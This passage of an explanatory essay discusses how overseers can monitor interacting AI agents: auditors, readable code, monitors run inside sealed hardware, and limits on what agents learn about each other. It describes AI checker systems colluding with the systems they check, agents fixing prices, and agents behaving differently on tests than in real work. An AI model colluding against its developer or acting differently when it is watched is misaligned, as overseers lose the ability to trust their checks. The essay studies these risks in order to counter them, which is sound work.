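The arrangements in the table depend on the agents being ignorant of one another, or of what will happen to them, but nothing has to be hidden from the people responsible for the agents. An auditor could see both department heads' private advice without changing what either head wants to do, as long as he doesn't tell either one what the other was advised. Stablecoin regulators similarly receive weekly reports that token holders don't see.

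Agents may cooperate with one another at someone else's expense, as the bidders in Kumatori did. Developers use some AI systems to check others, which fails if the checker and the system it checks cooperate against the developer. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more as they learned more about each other. They conclude that developers may need to control how much AI agents can find out about one another.

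Readable code also helps overseers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that regulators and security teams can inspect and test a strategy written as code, and can sometimes prove it safe, but can't easily read one hidden in a neural network. A developer might therefore want agents whose code people can read but other agents can't.

Sealed hardware makes this combination harder to achieve, because if the agents don't reach a deal, even their owners never see what they said. Bottazzi and Park say a natural next step is to repeat their experiment inside such hardware, but they don't yet know how to score answers that outsiders can't see. Two agents could also use this privacy to fix prices. To prevent this, overseers could approve the program in advance, since the hardware can prove which program it is running. That program could include a monitor that reports only whether the agents broke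 a rule. If someone has to read the full conversation, it should be an independent auditor, because an investor who read it could copy the invention.

Testing an agent from outside is a weak substitute for this kind of access. Duclaux and colleagues note that if overseers see only an agent's behavior on a set of test cases, it can behave differently in every other case without their noticing. Tests therefore deter misconduct only if the agent can't tell them from real work. Alice's simulation of Bobble's assistant also depends on the assistant being unable to tell the difference, a condition Kovařík and colleagues expect to become harder to meet as AI agents grow more capable.
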